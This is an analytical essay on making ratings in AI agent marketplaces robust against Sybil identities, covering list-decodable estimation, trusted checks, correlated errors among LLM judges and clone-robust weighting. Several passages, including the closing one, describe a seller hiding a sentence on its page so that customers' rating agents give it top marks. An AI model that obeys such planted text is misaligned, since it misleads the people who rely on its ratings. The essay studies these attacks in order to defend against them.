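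Exa, a search service, already uses AgentKit to enforce a limit per person. According to Exa's *World AgentKit*, each verified human gets 100 free requests a month across all their agents, after which the agents have to pay. Exa counts requests by an anonymous number for each human, so two agents with the same owner share one counter even if they use different wallets. A rating registry such as ERC-8004's could use such a counter instead of guessing from shared funders which wallets belong to the same person.

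One person may have good reasons to run 50 agents, and a limit of one rating per person for each seller could discard some of what the agents learn. If the agents buy from different sellers, the limit discards nothing, because each seller still receives a rating. If several use the same seller, the site can count the median of their scores as one rating. This loses some information, but less than one might expect from the number of agents, because agents with the same owner often make the same mistakes.

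Delegation could also make credentials easier to rent, because the owner would only have to authorise a stranger's agent instead of handing over a key or appearing for a scan. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues for explicit grants of authority, open identification of agents as AI, and enforceable limits on what they may do. A grant that covered only a few purchases and expired after a week would be worth less to a renter than a general one.

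A limit per person also relies on people judging independently, which employees may not do. A company with 500 verified staff could ask each of them, or each of their agents, to give its product five stars. All 500 credentials would be genuine, and the company would have paid nobody for them.

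## Several candidate answers and a few trusted checks

Even if every account belongs to a verified person, false ratings can outnumber honest ones, and then no single estimate is reliable. Because the honest ratings are still in the data, a method that returns several answers can guarantee that one is near the truth. A user can then identify that answer by making a few trustworthy ratings.

### A list of possible answers

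Suppose 30 honest raters score a service on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker adds 30 ratings with the same spread around 0.6 and another 30 around 0.9. The mean and the median are now both about 0.6, twice the honest average. The honest fraction, α = n/(n + m), is one third.

Someone who sees only the 90 ratings and knows that at least a third are honest cannot tell which group to believe, but can rule out most other values for the honest average. If that average were 0.45, for example, 11 or 12 honest ratings would lie between 0.4 and 0.5, but only about eight ratings of any kind do. The remaining possible averages are near 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

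List-decodable estimation returns at most a set number of answers and guarantees that at least one is within a stated error of the truth. The name comes from coding theory, where a receiver who cannot reconstruct a garbled message with certainty may accept a list of possible messages. Balcan, Blum and Vempala applied the idea to clustering in 2008, and *Learning from Untrusted Data* extended it to high-dimensional data with a large majority of arbitrary false entries.

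### The price of a decoy

In the example, the attacker needed 30 identities for each decoy, as many as there were honest raters. Every n false ratings add one entry to the list, so it has about 1 + m/n entries, which equals 1/α. A decoy therefore costs c × n, the same as breaking the median, but it only makes the list one entry longer.

Groups can overlap at the edges, so their sizes can't simply be added to limit the number of candidates. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of a limit for normally distributed scores. The proof assigns every rating to the nearest candidate. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of the honest group implied by each candidate must be assigned to that candidate, so each candidate receives at least α/2 of all the ratings. A list of 4/α candidates would need twice as many ratings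 as there are, so the list must be shorter.

Decoys close to the honest group cost less, because the honest ratings supply part of them. They also mislead the user less.

Honest raters may disagree. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) studies data with several honest groups, some of them smaller than the mass of false entries. An attacker can make several copies of the smallest honest group, each centred on a different rating. A list that includes every honest group therefore needs at least as many entries as there are honest groups, plus the number of false ratings divided by the size of the smallest honest group. If 60 business customers and 20 private customers hold different views of a service, and an attacker adds 100 ratings, the list needs at least 2 + 100/20 = 7 entries.

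### How large the error can be

The guarantee allows for some error because a method may find a group that mixes false ratings with only a few of the honest ones. Chen and colleagues explain that earlier methods look for a set of ratings that includes at least a share α of the honest ones. Such a method cannot distinguish the honest group from an unusual subset of it, and its error can be as large as the distance between the two averages.

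That distance depends on how far honest ratings stray. If the site knows only their variance, one honest rating in a hundred may lie ten standard deviations from the mean, since this adds at most 0.01 × 10² = 1 unit to the variance. If honest ratings follow a normal distribution, the highest one per cent lie on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. In *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) summarise the best possible errors for lists of about 1/α candidates, which are of the order of 1/√α standard deviations when only the variance is limited and √log(1/α) for normal data.

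The following table leaves out constant factors and assumes 100 honest ratings. The last column uses the 0.27-cent gas fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base.

| Honest fraction (α) | False ratings | Candidates, about | Error, variance limited | Error, normal data | Gas fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 200 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | $0.54 |
| 1/10 | 900 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 | $2.43 |
| 1/100 | 9,900 | 100 | 10 | 2.1 | $26.73 |
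| 1/1,000 | 99,900 | 1,000 | 32 | 2.6 | $269.73 |

The algorithm in *Learning from Untrusted Data* comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible error for data with limited variance. It first gives every rating its own estimate, then pulls the estimates together by requiring them all to fit inside a small ellipse. False ratings can affect the honest raters' estimates only by changing the shape of this ellipse, and the algorithm removes as outliers any that change it much. It then sorts the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the process within each and returns one answer per cluster.

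A longer list can be more accurate. For normal data, Chen and colleagues prove that a list of

K = exp(C log²(1/α)/δ²)

candidates is enough to bring one of them within δ standard deviations of the truth, where C is a constant. No method can manage with a much shorter list. Before their work, nobody knew whether such accuracy was possible with a list whose length did not depend on the number of items.

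The list has to be longer than 1/α because nearby decoys can share ratings. Chen and colleagues show this by putting half of all the data in one large cloud. The cloud already contains nearly all the ratings that a small honest group a short distance away would have, so the attacker only has to add the few that lie far out. With many items, the attacker can place such decoys in many directions.

Higher accuracy requires many more candidates. If C were 1 and a third of the ratings were honest, reducing the error to half a standard deviation would take 125 candidates, and reducing it to a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 240 million. The paper's algorithm for finding the list also needs more than exp(K) ratings, which is a 55-digit number for 125 candidates.

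### Guessing the honest fraction

The list is certain to include the truth only if the site knows a lower limit for α. In the example, a site that assumed α was at least a third would ignore any group with fewer than a third of the ratings. If the attacker adds two identities, one to each decoy, each decoy has 31 ratings and the total rises to 92. A third of that is 30.7, so the site keeps both decoys but ignores the honest group of 30, and the list no longer includes the truth.

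A cautious site can assume a lower honest fraction, such as one tenth, and accept any group of at least ten among the 92 ratings. This brings back the honest group, but it also lets the attacker split the 62 false ratings into six decoys. The price of a decoy therefore depends on the smallest group the site will accept, and it equals c × n only if the site guesses α exactly.

The algorithm of Dmitriev and colleagues needs only a lower limit on the size of each honest group and works out the actual sizes itself. If the groups are far apart, setting the limit too low makes the list of candidate answers longer but does not make the answer for a large group less accurate.

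An operator who knows the price of an identity, c, can turn an attacker's budget, V, into a lower bound on the honest fraction, α. The attacker can buy at most V/c identities, so with n honest ratings, α is at least n/(n + V/c). With 100 honest ratings and identities at 0.27 cents each, a $10 budget gives an α of at least 2.6 per cent and a list of about 38 candidates. A $100 budget gives about 370 candidates. The bound approaches zero as c does.

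### One score or many

For a single score on a bounded scale, a long enough list of candidates will include one close to the true score even without any ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 always include one within 0.1 of the true score. If α may be as low as 0.01, the method returns about 100 candidates, but 100 evenly spaced values chosen without any data would include one within 0.005.

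Lists become useful when each rater scores many items. With 20 items and five possible values for each, a list of every combination would have 95 trillion entries. A list built from the ratings still has only about 1/α entries, because an attacker needs a whole group of raters to make each combination believable.

The error bounds also become more useful. They limit the distance between two complete sets of scores, and this limit does not grow with the number of items. If one candidate on the list is two standard deviations from the true scores of 400 items, and the error is spread evenly, each item is off by 2/√400, or 0.1 standard deviations. A typical honest rater's scores are off by a full standard deviation per item. To achieve such a bound, the algorithm in *Learning from Untrusted Data* needs about as many honest raters as items, and each must score every item.

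### Choosing from the list

A verified rating is one that the user of the score knows is honest because they made or checked it. *Learning from Untrusted Data* introduced the semi-verified model, in which a site has a large set of ratings, of which a fraction α are honest, and a small set of verified ratings. The site can use the verified ratings to choose from the list of candidate answers.

In the first example, the user could try the service and rate it. The two candidates nearest the truth are 0.3 and 0.6, with a midpoint of 0.45. One verified rating has a 6.7 per cent chance of falling above the midpoint, which would select the wrong candidate. Averaging four verified ratings reduces that chance to 0.13 per cent.

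Chen and colleagues use the same test when each rating covers many items. For each pair of candidates, the test checks on which side of the midpoint of the line between them the average of the verified ratings falls. The user keeps a candidate that wins all its tests against distant rivals. Each extra verified rating reduces the chance of a mistake by a constant factor, so the number of ratings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

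Suppose one candidate is exactly right and all the others are three standard deviations away. To choose correctly with 99 per cent probability, the user needs three verified ratings for a list of three, nine for a list of a thousand and 14 for a list of a million. Against 100 honest raters, an attacker would need about 100 million false identities to create the list of a million.

A method that estimates scores from verified ratings can also produce a list of candidate estimates from unverified ones. Suppose three verified ratings are enough for the method to work. If a tenth of the unverified ratings are honest, a random group of three contains only honest ones about once in a thousand tries. Applying the method to each of a few thousand random groups therefore very probably produces a list that includes a good estimate.

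The user could ignore the unverified ratings and average the verified ones. Estimating the scores of d items with a total error of δ standard deviations this way takes about d/δ² verified ratings, each covering all the items. With the longer lists of Chen and colleagues, about log K/δ² are enough. For 1,000 items, an honest fraction of one third and an error of half a standard deviation, that is about 19 verified ratings instead of 4,000, assuming the constants are 1. With fewer than about five items, averaging the verified ratings alone would take fewer.

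For a single score, unverified ratings may add nothing. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each entry has its own known chance of being false. Verified ratings have a chance of zero. For scores on a bounded scale, they show that the best possible squared error is of the order of the smallest value of

1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of ratings whose chance of being false is at most t. A method that uses only ratings below the best threshold t does as well as any other, apart from a constant factor.

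With ten verified ratings alone, the formula gives 0.1. Adding 10,000 ratings that are 90 per cent false raises it to 0.81, so the site should discard the added ratings. They would help only if fewer than about 32 per cent were false, or 10 per cent if the site had 100 verified ratings. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest using each source's past performance to estimate its chance of being false, but new accounts have no past performance to use.

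The theorem also covers ratings of many items, if the site assumes only a limit on the size of the ratings. In the worst case, honest ratings vary in only one direction, as if a rater generous to one item were equally generous to all, so many items carry no more information than one. The advantage of lists for many items therefore depends on honest raters making different errors on different items.

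### A crowd of raters and one careful checker

In most rating systems, nobody scores every item. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows how to find the best items when most raters may be dishonest. Each rater scores a few randomly assigned items, and the site's operator scores a few too.

Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they should form one large cluster. If they make up a tenth of 1,000 raters, this cluster has 100 members, and there can be at most ten separate clusters of that size. The operator compares each cluster's verdicts with their own and keeps the cluster that matches most closely.

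The operator can find the right cluster with few checks. Suppose that all verdicts are yes or no and that one cluster is always right. A cluster that is wrong on a tenth of the items agrees with the operator on 66 random items with probability 0.9⁶⁶, or just under one in a thousand. So 66 checks are enough to reject nine such clusters with 99 per cent probability. If the attacker creates 99 such clusters, the operator needs 88 checks for the same probability.

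Forming the clusters is harder, because two raters who have each scored a few items out of thousands probably have none in common. The algorithm therefore works on the whole table of raters and items at once:

1. For every rater, it guesses which items the rater would put in the top group, for example the top fifth. The guesses should fit the ratings that the rater gave, but the rows of the table may follow only a few distinct patterns. (The algorithm enforces this by limiting the table's nuclear norm, a mathematical stand-in for the number of independent patterns.) Random errors fit no common pattern, so this limit filters most of them out.
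2. It scores each row by adding up the operator's own ratings of the items that the row selects.
3. It averages the best-scoring rows, taking as many as there are reliable raters, and turns the average into a definite set of items.

Every row must select the same number of items. Without this rule, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items and bottom marks to the rest would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only a tenth.

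Honest raters may be stricter or more lenient than the operator, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. Raters who match the operator's yes-or-no verdict only three times in five are good enough, but the error bound is three times as large as for raters whose verdicts match the operator's on average.

The main theorem applies when there are as many items as raters. Let s be the share of items the operator wants to select, and measure quality from 0 to 1. If each rater scores about 1/(sα³δ⁴) items and the operator scores about log(1/(αsδ))/(sδ²), then with 99 per cent probability the selected items are on average at most δ worse than the best ones. The table shows these numbers, without constant factors, for an operator who wants the top fifth of items and accepts an error of 0.2.

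| Honest fraction (α) | Items per rater | Items for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25,000 | 490 |
| 1/10 | 3.1 million | 690 |
| 1/100 | 3.1 billion | 980 |

Cutting the honest fraction from a tenth to a hundredth multiplies each rater's workload by a thousand but increases the operator's by only 42 per cent. Neither workload depends on the size of the site, although the site must have at least as many items as each rater has to score. Steinhardt and colleagues say that each rater's workload could probably be lower, while the operator's is close to the minimum.

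If α falls because an attacker opens more accounts, each honest rater's work increases somewhat less. In a more general version of the theorem, each rater's work is proportional to the number of items per rater, which new accounts reduce. As long as there are still at least as many items as raters, a tenfold fall in α then increases each honest rater's work a hundredfold. The attacker's accounts can rate automatically, so the extra work falls mainly on honest people.

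### Smaller honest minorities

With far more raters than items, a much smaller honest fraction is enough. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) show this for items that are either good or bad. Any two items have four possible pairs of verdicts, and honest raters who make no mistakes all give the true pair. If more than a quarter of the raters are honest, the true pair makes up more than a quarter of the answers. All four pairs cannot exceed a quarter, so the site can rule out at least one. Doing this for every pair of items leaves only a few possible sets of verdicts for the whole site, apart from small differences. The site can then choose between them using a fixed number of verified items.

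If each rater scores ten items, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and a fraction of honest raters above 1/1,024 is enough. If honest raters get one item in ten wrong, this threshold rises to about 1/357. At the threshold, attackers can make every pattern equally common, so the ratings contain no information.

If there are n items and each rater scores k of them, the method needs on the order of nᵏ raters, because it needs enough ratings of every combination of k items. With 1,000 items, that is a million raters if each scores two, and 10³⁰ if each scores ten.

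Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, need far fewer ratings because they remove dishonest raters along the way. They hire a crowd to label examples, such as pictures, for training a classifier, and can ask a trusted expert a few questions. Suppose 20 per cent of the workers are honest, and the honest ones are wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. Then at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.2, or 80.2 per cent, of the workers can support a false answer, so any answer with more support than that must be right.

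If fewer agree, the algorithm asks the expert and removes everyone who was wrong. This removes either the majority or a minority that makes up at least 19.8 per cent of the workers. About five checks are enough to raise the honest share from a fifth to more than half. Attackers can avoid removal only by answering correctly, which helps the site just as much. The number of questions to the expert does not grow with the amount of data.

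The proof assumes that all workers come from one fixed pool. If identities are easy to create, an attacker can replace each removed account with a new one, so the site would have to close the pool to new accounts before it starts checking.

### Random assignment and independent errors

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the site assigns items to raters at random, which makes it much harder to attack a single item. If a site has 10,000 items and each account scores 100 of them, an account has a 1 per cent chance of receiving any given item. An attacker therefore needs about 100 accounts for each false rating of a chosen item, compared with one account when raters choose what to rate.

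Random assignment suits tasks such as grading essays in an online course, which Steinhardt and colleagues had in mind. It does not suit customer reviews, for the same reason that Astraea's random assignment of voters does not. A registry of AI agents could pay raters to test randomly chosen services, but it would also have to pay the false raters.

The operator must also keep the checks secret. Steinhardt and colleagues have the operator choose and score items only after everyone else has submitted their ratings. If attackers knew which items the operator would check, they could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

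Even with random assignment and secret checks, the theorem limits only the average error. An operator who selects 1,000 items with a tolerance of 0.01 may include ten worthless ones and still be within the guarantee. An attacker who wants to promote one product can therefore join the reliable cluster by rating everything else honestly, then lie about that product. Random checks will rarely include it.

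The theorem also requires reliable raters to make independent errors, although dishonest raters may collude freely. If all the reliable raters have read the same mistaken article about a product, their cluster agrees with the operator on nearly everything else but gives that product a wrong score.

Shared errors can also split the honest raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are reliable but fall into five groups of 20, each with its own bias, large enough to change which items its members rank highest. If only one group ranks items as the operator would, the site has to assume an honest fraction of one fiftieth instead of one tenth, and the theorem then requires 125 times as many ratings from each rater. Raters that run the same AI model are especially likely to share errors.

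## When raters are copies of the same AI model

A person with one AI agent can use a short program to start a thousand copies of it, and each copy can open an account and submit ratings. Copies can distort a score in three ways, and a defence against one way may do nothing against the others.

One principal may run many agents to deceive. This is an ordinary Sybil attack, except that the false identities can now buy services and write plausible reviews without human labour.

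Honest principals may also run agents built on the same model, and those agents tend to make the same errors. Suppose 100 customers of a translation service each have an agent check its Finnish translations, and all the agents run a model that reads Finnish badly. The ratings come from 100 separate, honest people, but they may all be wrong in the same direction.

Finally, one flaw or misleading input can corrupt the ratings from every copy of a model at once. For example, a seller might hide a sentence on its web page that makes one model give it top marks. The model's ratings of other sellers are unaffected, but for this seller the contamination fraction rises from zero to the model's share of the raters.

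### How many raters a crowd of copies is worth

Suppose N raters score an item and each rating has an error with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

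σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

Independent raters would have a variance of σ²/N. The N raters are therefore only as good as

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

| Correlation (ρ) | 10 raters count as | 100 raters count as | 10,000 raters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

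The effective number of raters never exceeds 1/ρ, however many join. Each rater's error has a part that all the raters share, with variance ρσ², and a private part. Averaging cancels the private parts and leaves the shared one. If σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.5, the shared part has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so the average rating from a million copies is still typically about 7 points off. A site that mistook 100 copies for independent raters would publish a standard error of one point. A median doesn't help, because the shared error shifts every rating.

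### How often different models make the same mistake

The correlation would be a minor problem if agents from different companies erred independently, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

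Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the correlation between models' errors to estimate how many independent raters they were equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent raters.

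All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94 per cent. Across four datasets, established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

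Human raters' errors are also correlated, though less so. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three sentence datasets. If the formula holds for larger groups, 100 annotators would be equivalent to between 6 and 11 independent ones.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured panels that judge which of two answers is better. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a labelling system for online shops, reports the same statistic for its own panel.

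| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: several models, each with several set-ups | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

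The three leading models in the fourth row come from different companies and were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies added little independence among leading models. Mixing strong and weak models added more, since the errors of a leading model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

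The best available evidence suggests that correlation is higher among agents built on a single model than among agents built on a mixture of models. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Two agents with identical weights and instructions should agree even more closely, so 0.5 is a cautious value for copies.

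A majority vote among models can also do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best model 90.5 per cent, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. When models erred, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, did better than each of its members, so a panel can still be worth having if its users don't count each model as an independent rater.

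### What robust panels of AI judges achieve

AI developers often average the scores of several AI judges. In June 2026, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, replaced the average with the geometric median. Each judge gives an answer several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness, which together mark a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. If all but a share ε of the judges are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within

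r(1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε)

of it, wherever the other judges are. At 40 per cent contamination this limit is 1.34r, and at one half it disappears, as it does for the ordinary median.

They tested the method with 13 open-weight models of 4 to 675 billion parameters, mostly in panels of three, on three sets of answers with reference scores. For each answer, they replaced each judge's scores with false ones at a set rate of up to 50 per cent. The false scores were all zeros, mirror images of the true scores, random mixtures of top and bottom marks, or values far outside the scale.

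When 30 per cent of scores were randomly replaced with the top or bottom mark, the geometric median of three small judges' scores had a typical error of 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 4. The average of the same judges' scores had an error of 1.45, and a single model 18 times as large as the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. The geometric median was at most 0.3 better than the average when the false scores were zeros or mirror images, and up to 6.4 per cent worse when no scores were false.

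The geometric median had its largest advantage over the average when the false scores were extreme. With 40 per cent of scores false, the average was off by about 4,951 and the geometric median by 9.2, more than twice the length of the scale. At that rate, at least two of the three judges are false on 35 per cent of the answers, and no median is reliable when most judges are false. Discarding scores outside the scale would have removed most of these errors before any averaging.

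The experiment also corrupted each judge separately, whereas copies of a model fail on the same answers. If 101 judges each fail independently on 30 per cent of answers, false scores outnumber honest ones on fewer than one answer in 50,000, but if the judges are copies that fail together, all 101 scores are false on 30 per cent of answers.

Acharya and colleagues extended their guarantee to correlated judges, but the extended version is much weaker. Its error bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(s²E), where E is the effective number of judges and s is a safety margin below one half. This minimum is above zero only if E is greater than 4. In their data, whether one judge was close to the truth had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 with whether another was, so E could not exceed 2.2 however many such judges joined. The geometric median may still work well in such a panel, as it did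 in the tests, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### One flaw, every copy at once

Suppose a model supplies 40 per cent of an item's raters and somebody finds an input that makes it give top marks. The median moves as far as it would if those raters were Sybil identities, which is about one standard deviation for normally distributed scores. If the model supplies more than half of the raters, the attacker chooses the score. The attacker opens no accounts, so the identity cost c does not affect the attack.

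A model's past accuracy gives little warning that its copies will fail together. Acharya and colleagues found that 13 judges failed, on average, to produce a readable score on 3.4 per cent of the prompts in one multilingual collection, but the smallest model failed on 33 per cent. The software recorded each failure as a zero. If all of a market's raters ran that model, a large share of them would give false zeros on the same items, even if the market had chosen the model for its record on easier ones.

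The average correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues studied panels in which a few judges share a weakness that the rest do not have, and found that the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. They propose identifying the vulnerable group, for example with a small set of checked answers, and trusting a decision more when judges outside the group also support it. This requires someone to know the weakness before an attacker uses it.

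Mixing models offers some protection. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a company's design for a network in which different models answer questions and rank each other's answers. When prompts contained distracting or manipulative text, the network's accuracy fell by 0.12 per cent and a single model's fell by 6.20 per cent. A market could strengthen this protection by capping the total weight of each model, much as Solidago caps all unknown accounts. It would need proof of which model each agent runs, because a Sybil owner would otherwise declare whichever model had the most unused weight.

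### Giving duplicates no extra weight

A site could measure how similar agents are and make near-copies share one weight, instead of asking agents what they are. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out conditions for such rules. One is that adding a copy of one element should hardly change the weight of elements far from it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same idea to training AI systems on human preferences. It weights each answer by the size of the region of space closer to it than to any other answer, so two near-copies split one region.

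Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended the approach to any measure of distance, with posts in a news feed as their example. Their simplest rule works as follows:

1. Choose a radius and link every two posts that are no further apart than that.
2. Put posts with exactly the same links into one class. Give every class the same weight and divide it equally among the class's members.
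3. Repeat this for every radius from zero up to a cutoff, beyond which posts count as unrelated, and average the weights.

Exact copies fall into one class at every radius, so a thousand of them have the same combined weight as one. Close variants count separately at small radii and together at larger ones, so the proven limit on their combined weight depends on how widely they are spread, not on their number. But the limit is loose. For a feed of 41 posts, it falls below 100 per cent only if every variant's distance from the original is at most about 1/3,400 of the cutoff. In simulations with 30 posts, a campaign's share of the feed levelled off far below the limit, at roughly twice the ratio of its spread to the cutoff.

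An attacker can gain weight by making the copies differ. If 1,000 identical copies join 40 honest raters who are all far apart, the copies hold 1/41 of the weight, or 2.4 per cent. If the copies count as separate at half of the radii, they hold about half of the weight. For posts, the attacker has to write messages that differ in substance, which may weaken the campaign. For ratings, making the copies differ costs very little, because a site can compare raters only by what they have rated. Each copy can give random scores to 20 other services and then the desired score to the target. With 41 copies this takes 861 ratings, or $2.32 at the 0.27-cent gas fee on Base, compared with 11 cents against a plain median. In the hospital experiment, Sybils likewise defeated FoolsGold, which penalises similar participants, by adding independent noise.

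The rule also discounts genuine agreement. Berriaud and colleagues' test feed included six similar posts from independent users, and these lost weight along with the attacker's variants. This discount is useful when honest agents run the same model. If 30 of 40 honest raters run one model and give almost identical scores, the rule gives those 30 together about one eleventh of the total weight, which reflects how little independent information they supply. Clone-robust weighting therefore suits duplicates whose owners have no reason to hide them.

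### Proposals for communities of agents

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents to decide jointly what to accept into a shared knowledge base. Agents' votes are weighted by reputation, and newcomers have a fixed minimum weight. A lemma limits the extra influence of m Sybil identities to the order of m times that minimum. Because the limit is per identity, the total grows with m. If 40 established agents have a weight of 1 each and newcomers have 0.1, then 401 copies of one model can outvote them for $1.08 in gas fees on Base.

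Johnson acknowledges that thousands of agents could outweigh the trusted ones and calls for limits on how quickly new identities can be added, registration costs for operators and detection of suspicious behaviour. The design also keeps newcomers from reviewing until they have a track record. But agents can work around the clock, so copies can build a track record faster than people.

Johnson's simulation kept the population at 100 agents, so it did not test an attacker who adds more. With 40 honest agents, 82.6 per cent of accepted entries were good, compared with 79.1 per cent under a plain majority vote. With only 25 honest agents, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 per cent. Hiding votes until the end had the largest effect. When votes were visible, the share of good entries fell by more than 8 percentage points, because some simulated agents copied whichever voter had the highest reputation.

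Hiding votes does not make copies independent, because they can agree without seeing each other's votes. The reputation rule may even reward this agreement, since agents gain reputation when they vote with the final decision. If most reviewers run the same model and share an error, they win the vote and gain weight despite being wrong.

Other designs use tests or audits. In *Fortytwo*, a new participant must solve a range of test problems before it can rank answers, and the computing this takes is meant to discourage multiple identities. The test increases the computing needed for each copy, but every copy of a capable model can pass it. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose ranking agents by their clients' reports and auditing 1 to 5 per cent of these reports. One kind of audit compares the client's count of calls with the provider's, which fails if an attacker controls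 both. They also give new identities little influence at first and give more to those with a stake. Patient attackers can wait out the initial limit, so the protection against them comes mainly from the stake.

### One market, 1,000 copies

The earlier bounds give very different prices in the same market. Suppose 40 honest customers have rated a translation agent, and their ratings average 50 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent's owner runs 1,000 copies to raise the score, and each rating costs 0.27 cents.

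With a plain median, 41 copies are enough to choose the score, for 11 cents. The other 959 are superfluous.

Suppose Solidago's cap applies, and ten of the customers are fully trusted and 30 are unknown. The copies and the 30 unknown customers share a total weight of 3, of which the copies get 2.9, and this moves the median by 3.7 points. To choose the score, the owner also needs seven trusted accounts. At $30 each, the price verified World IDs once sold for, the attack costs about $213, including the copies' ratings.

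If weight depends on stake and each customer has deposited $20, the owner must put up slightly more than $800. Borrowing that amount for 30 days at 5 per cent a year costs $3.29. If the site checks one rating in a hundred and confiscates the whole stake behind any rating it finds to be false, the expected cost rises to $11.29.

If a rater's weight depends on how much it has paid and each customer has spent $20, the owner again has to match $800, but it pays that money to itself. With a 10 per cent commission, this costs the owner $80. If the only charge is a blockchain fee of 1.7 cents, the owner can match the $800 in a single payment and lose only the fee.

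If a site allows one rating per verified person, all 1,000 copies share their owner's credential and count as one rating, which moves the median by 0.3 points. To choose the score, the owner needs credentials from 40 more people, which cost $1,200 at $30 each. If the site accepts an American phone number as proof, the 40 numbers cost $10.40.

| Rule | Effect of the copies alone | Price of choosing one score | Price for 100 such services |
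|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | any score | $0.11 | $11 |
| Cap on unknown raters | 3.7 points | $213 | $480 |
| Stake, without confiscation | none | $3.29 | $3.29 to $329 |
| Payments, 10% commission | none | $80 | $8,000 |
| Payments, fixed fee | none | $0.02 | $1.70 |
| One rating per verified person | 0.3 points | $1,200 | $1,211 |

The ranking changes in the last column because an attacker can reuse credentials and trusted accounts, and can also reuse a deposit if the site lets it back several ratings, but must pay a commission on every sale. A commission can therefore be a stronger barrier than a verified identity against an attacker with many targets, unless the site also limits how many ratings each person may give.

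None of these rules reduces the errors that honest agents share. If the 40 customers' agents all run one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their ratings is only as accurate as the average of 1.95 independent ratings. Its standard error is 7.2 points, compared with 1.6 if the agents' errors were independent. That 7.2 points is about twice as far as the attacker could move the median under the cap.

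The prices also don't apply if the owner can manipulate the customers' own agents. Suppose 25 of the 40 agents run the same model, and the owner hides a sentence on its page that makes this model give a rating of 100. By writing one sentence, the owner raises the contamination fraction from zero to 62.5 per cent and the median to 100. Each of the 25 false ratings still comes from a verified person with a real payment and a real deposit.

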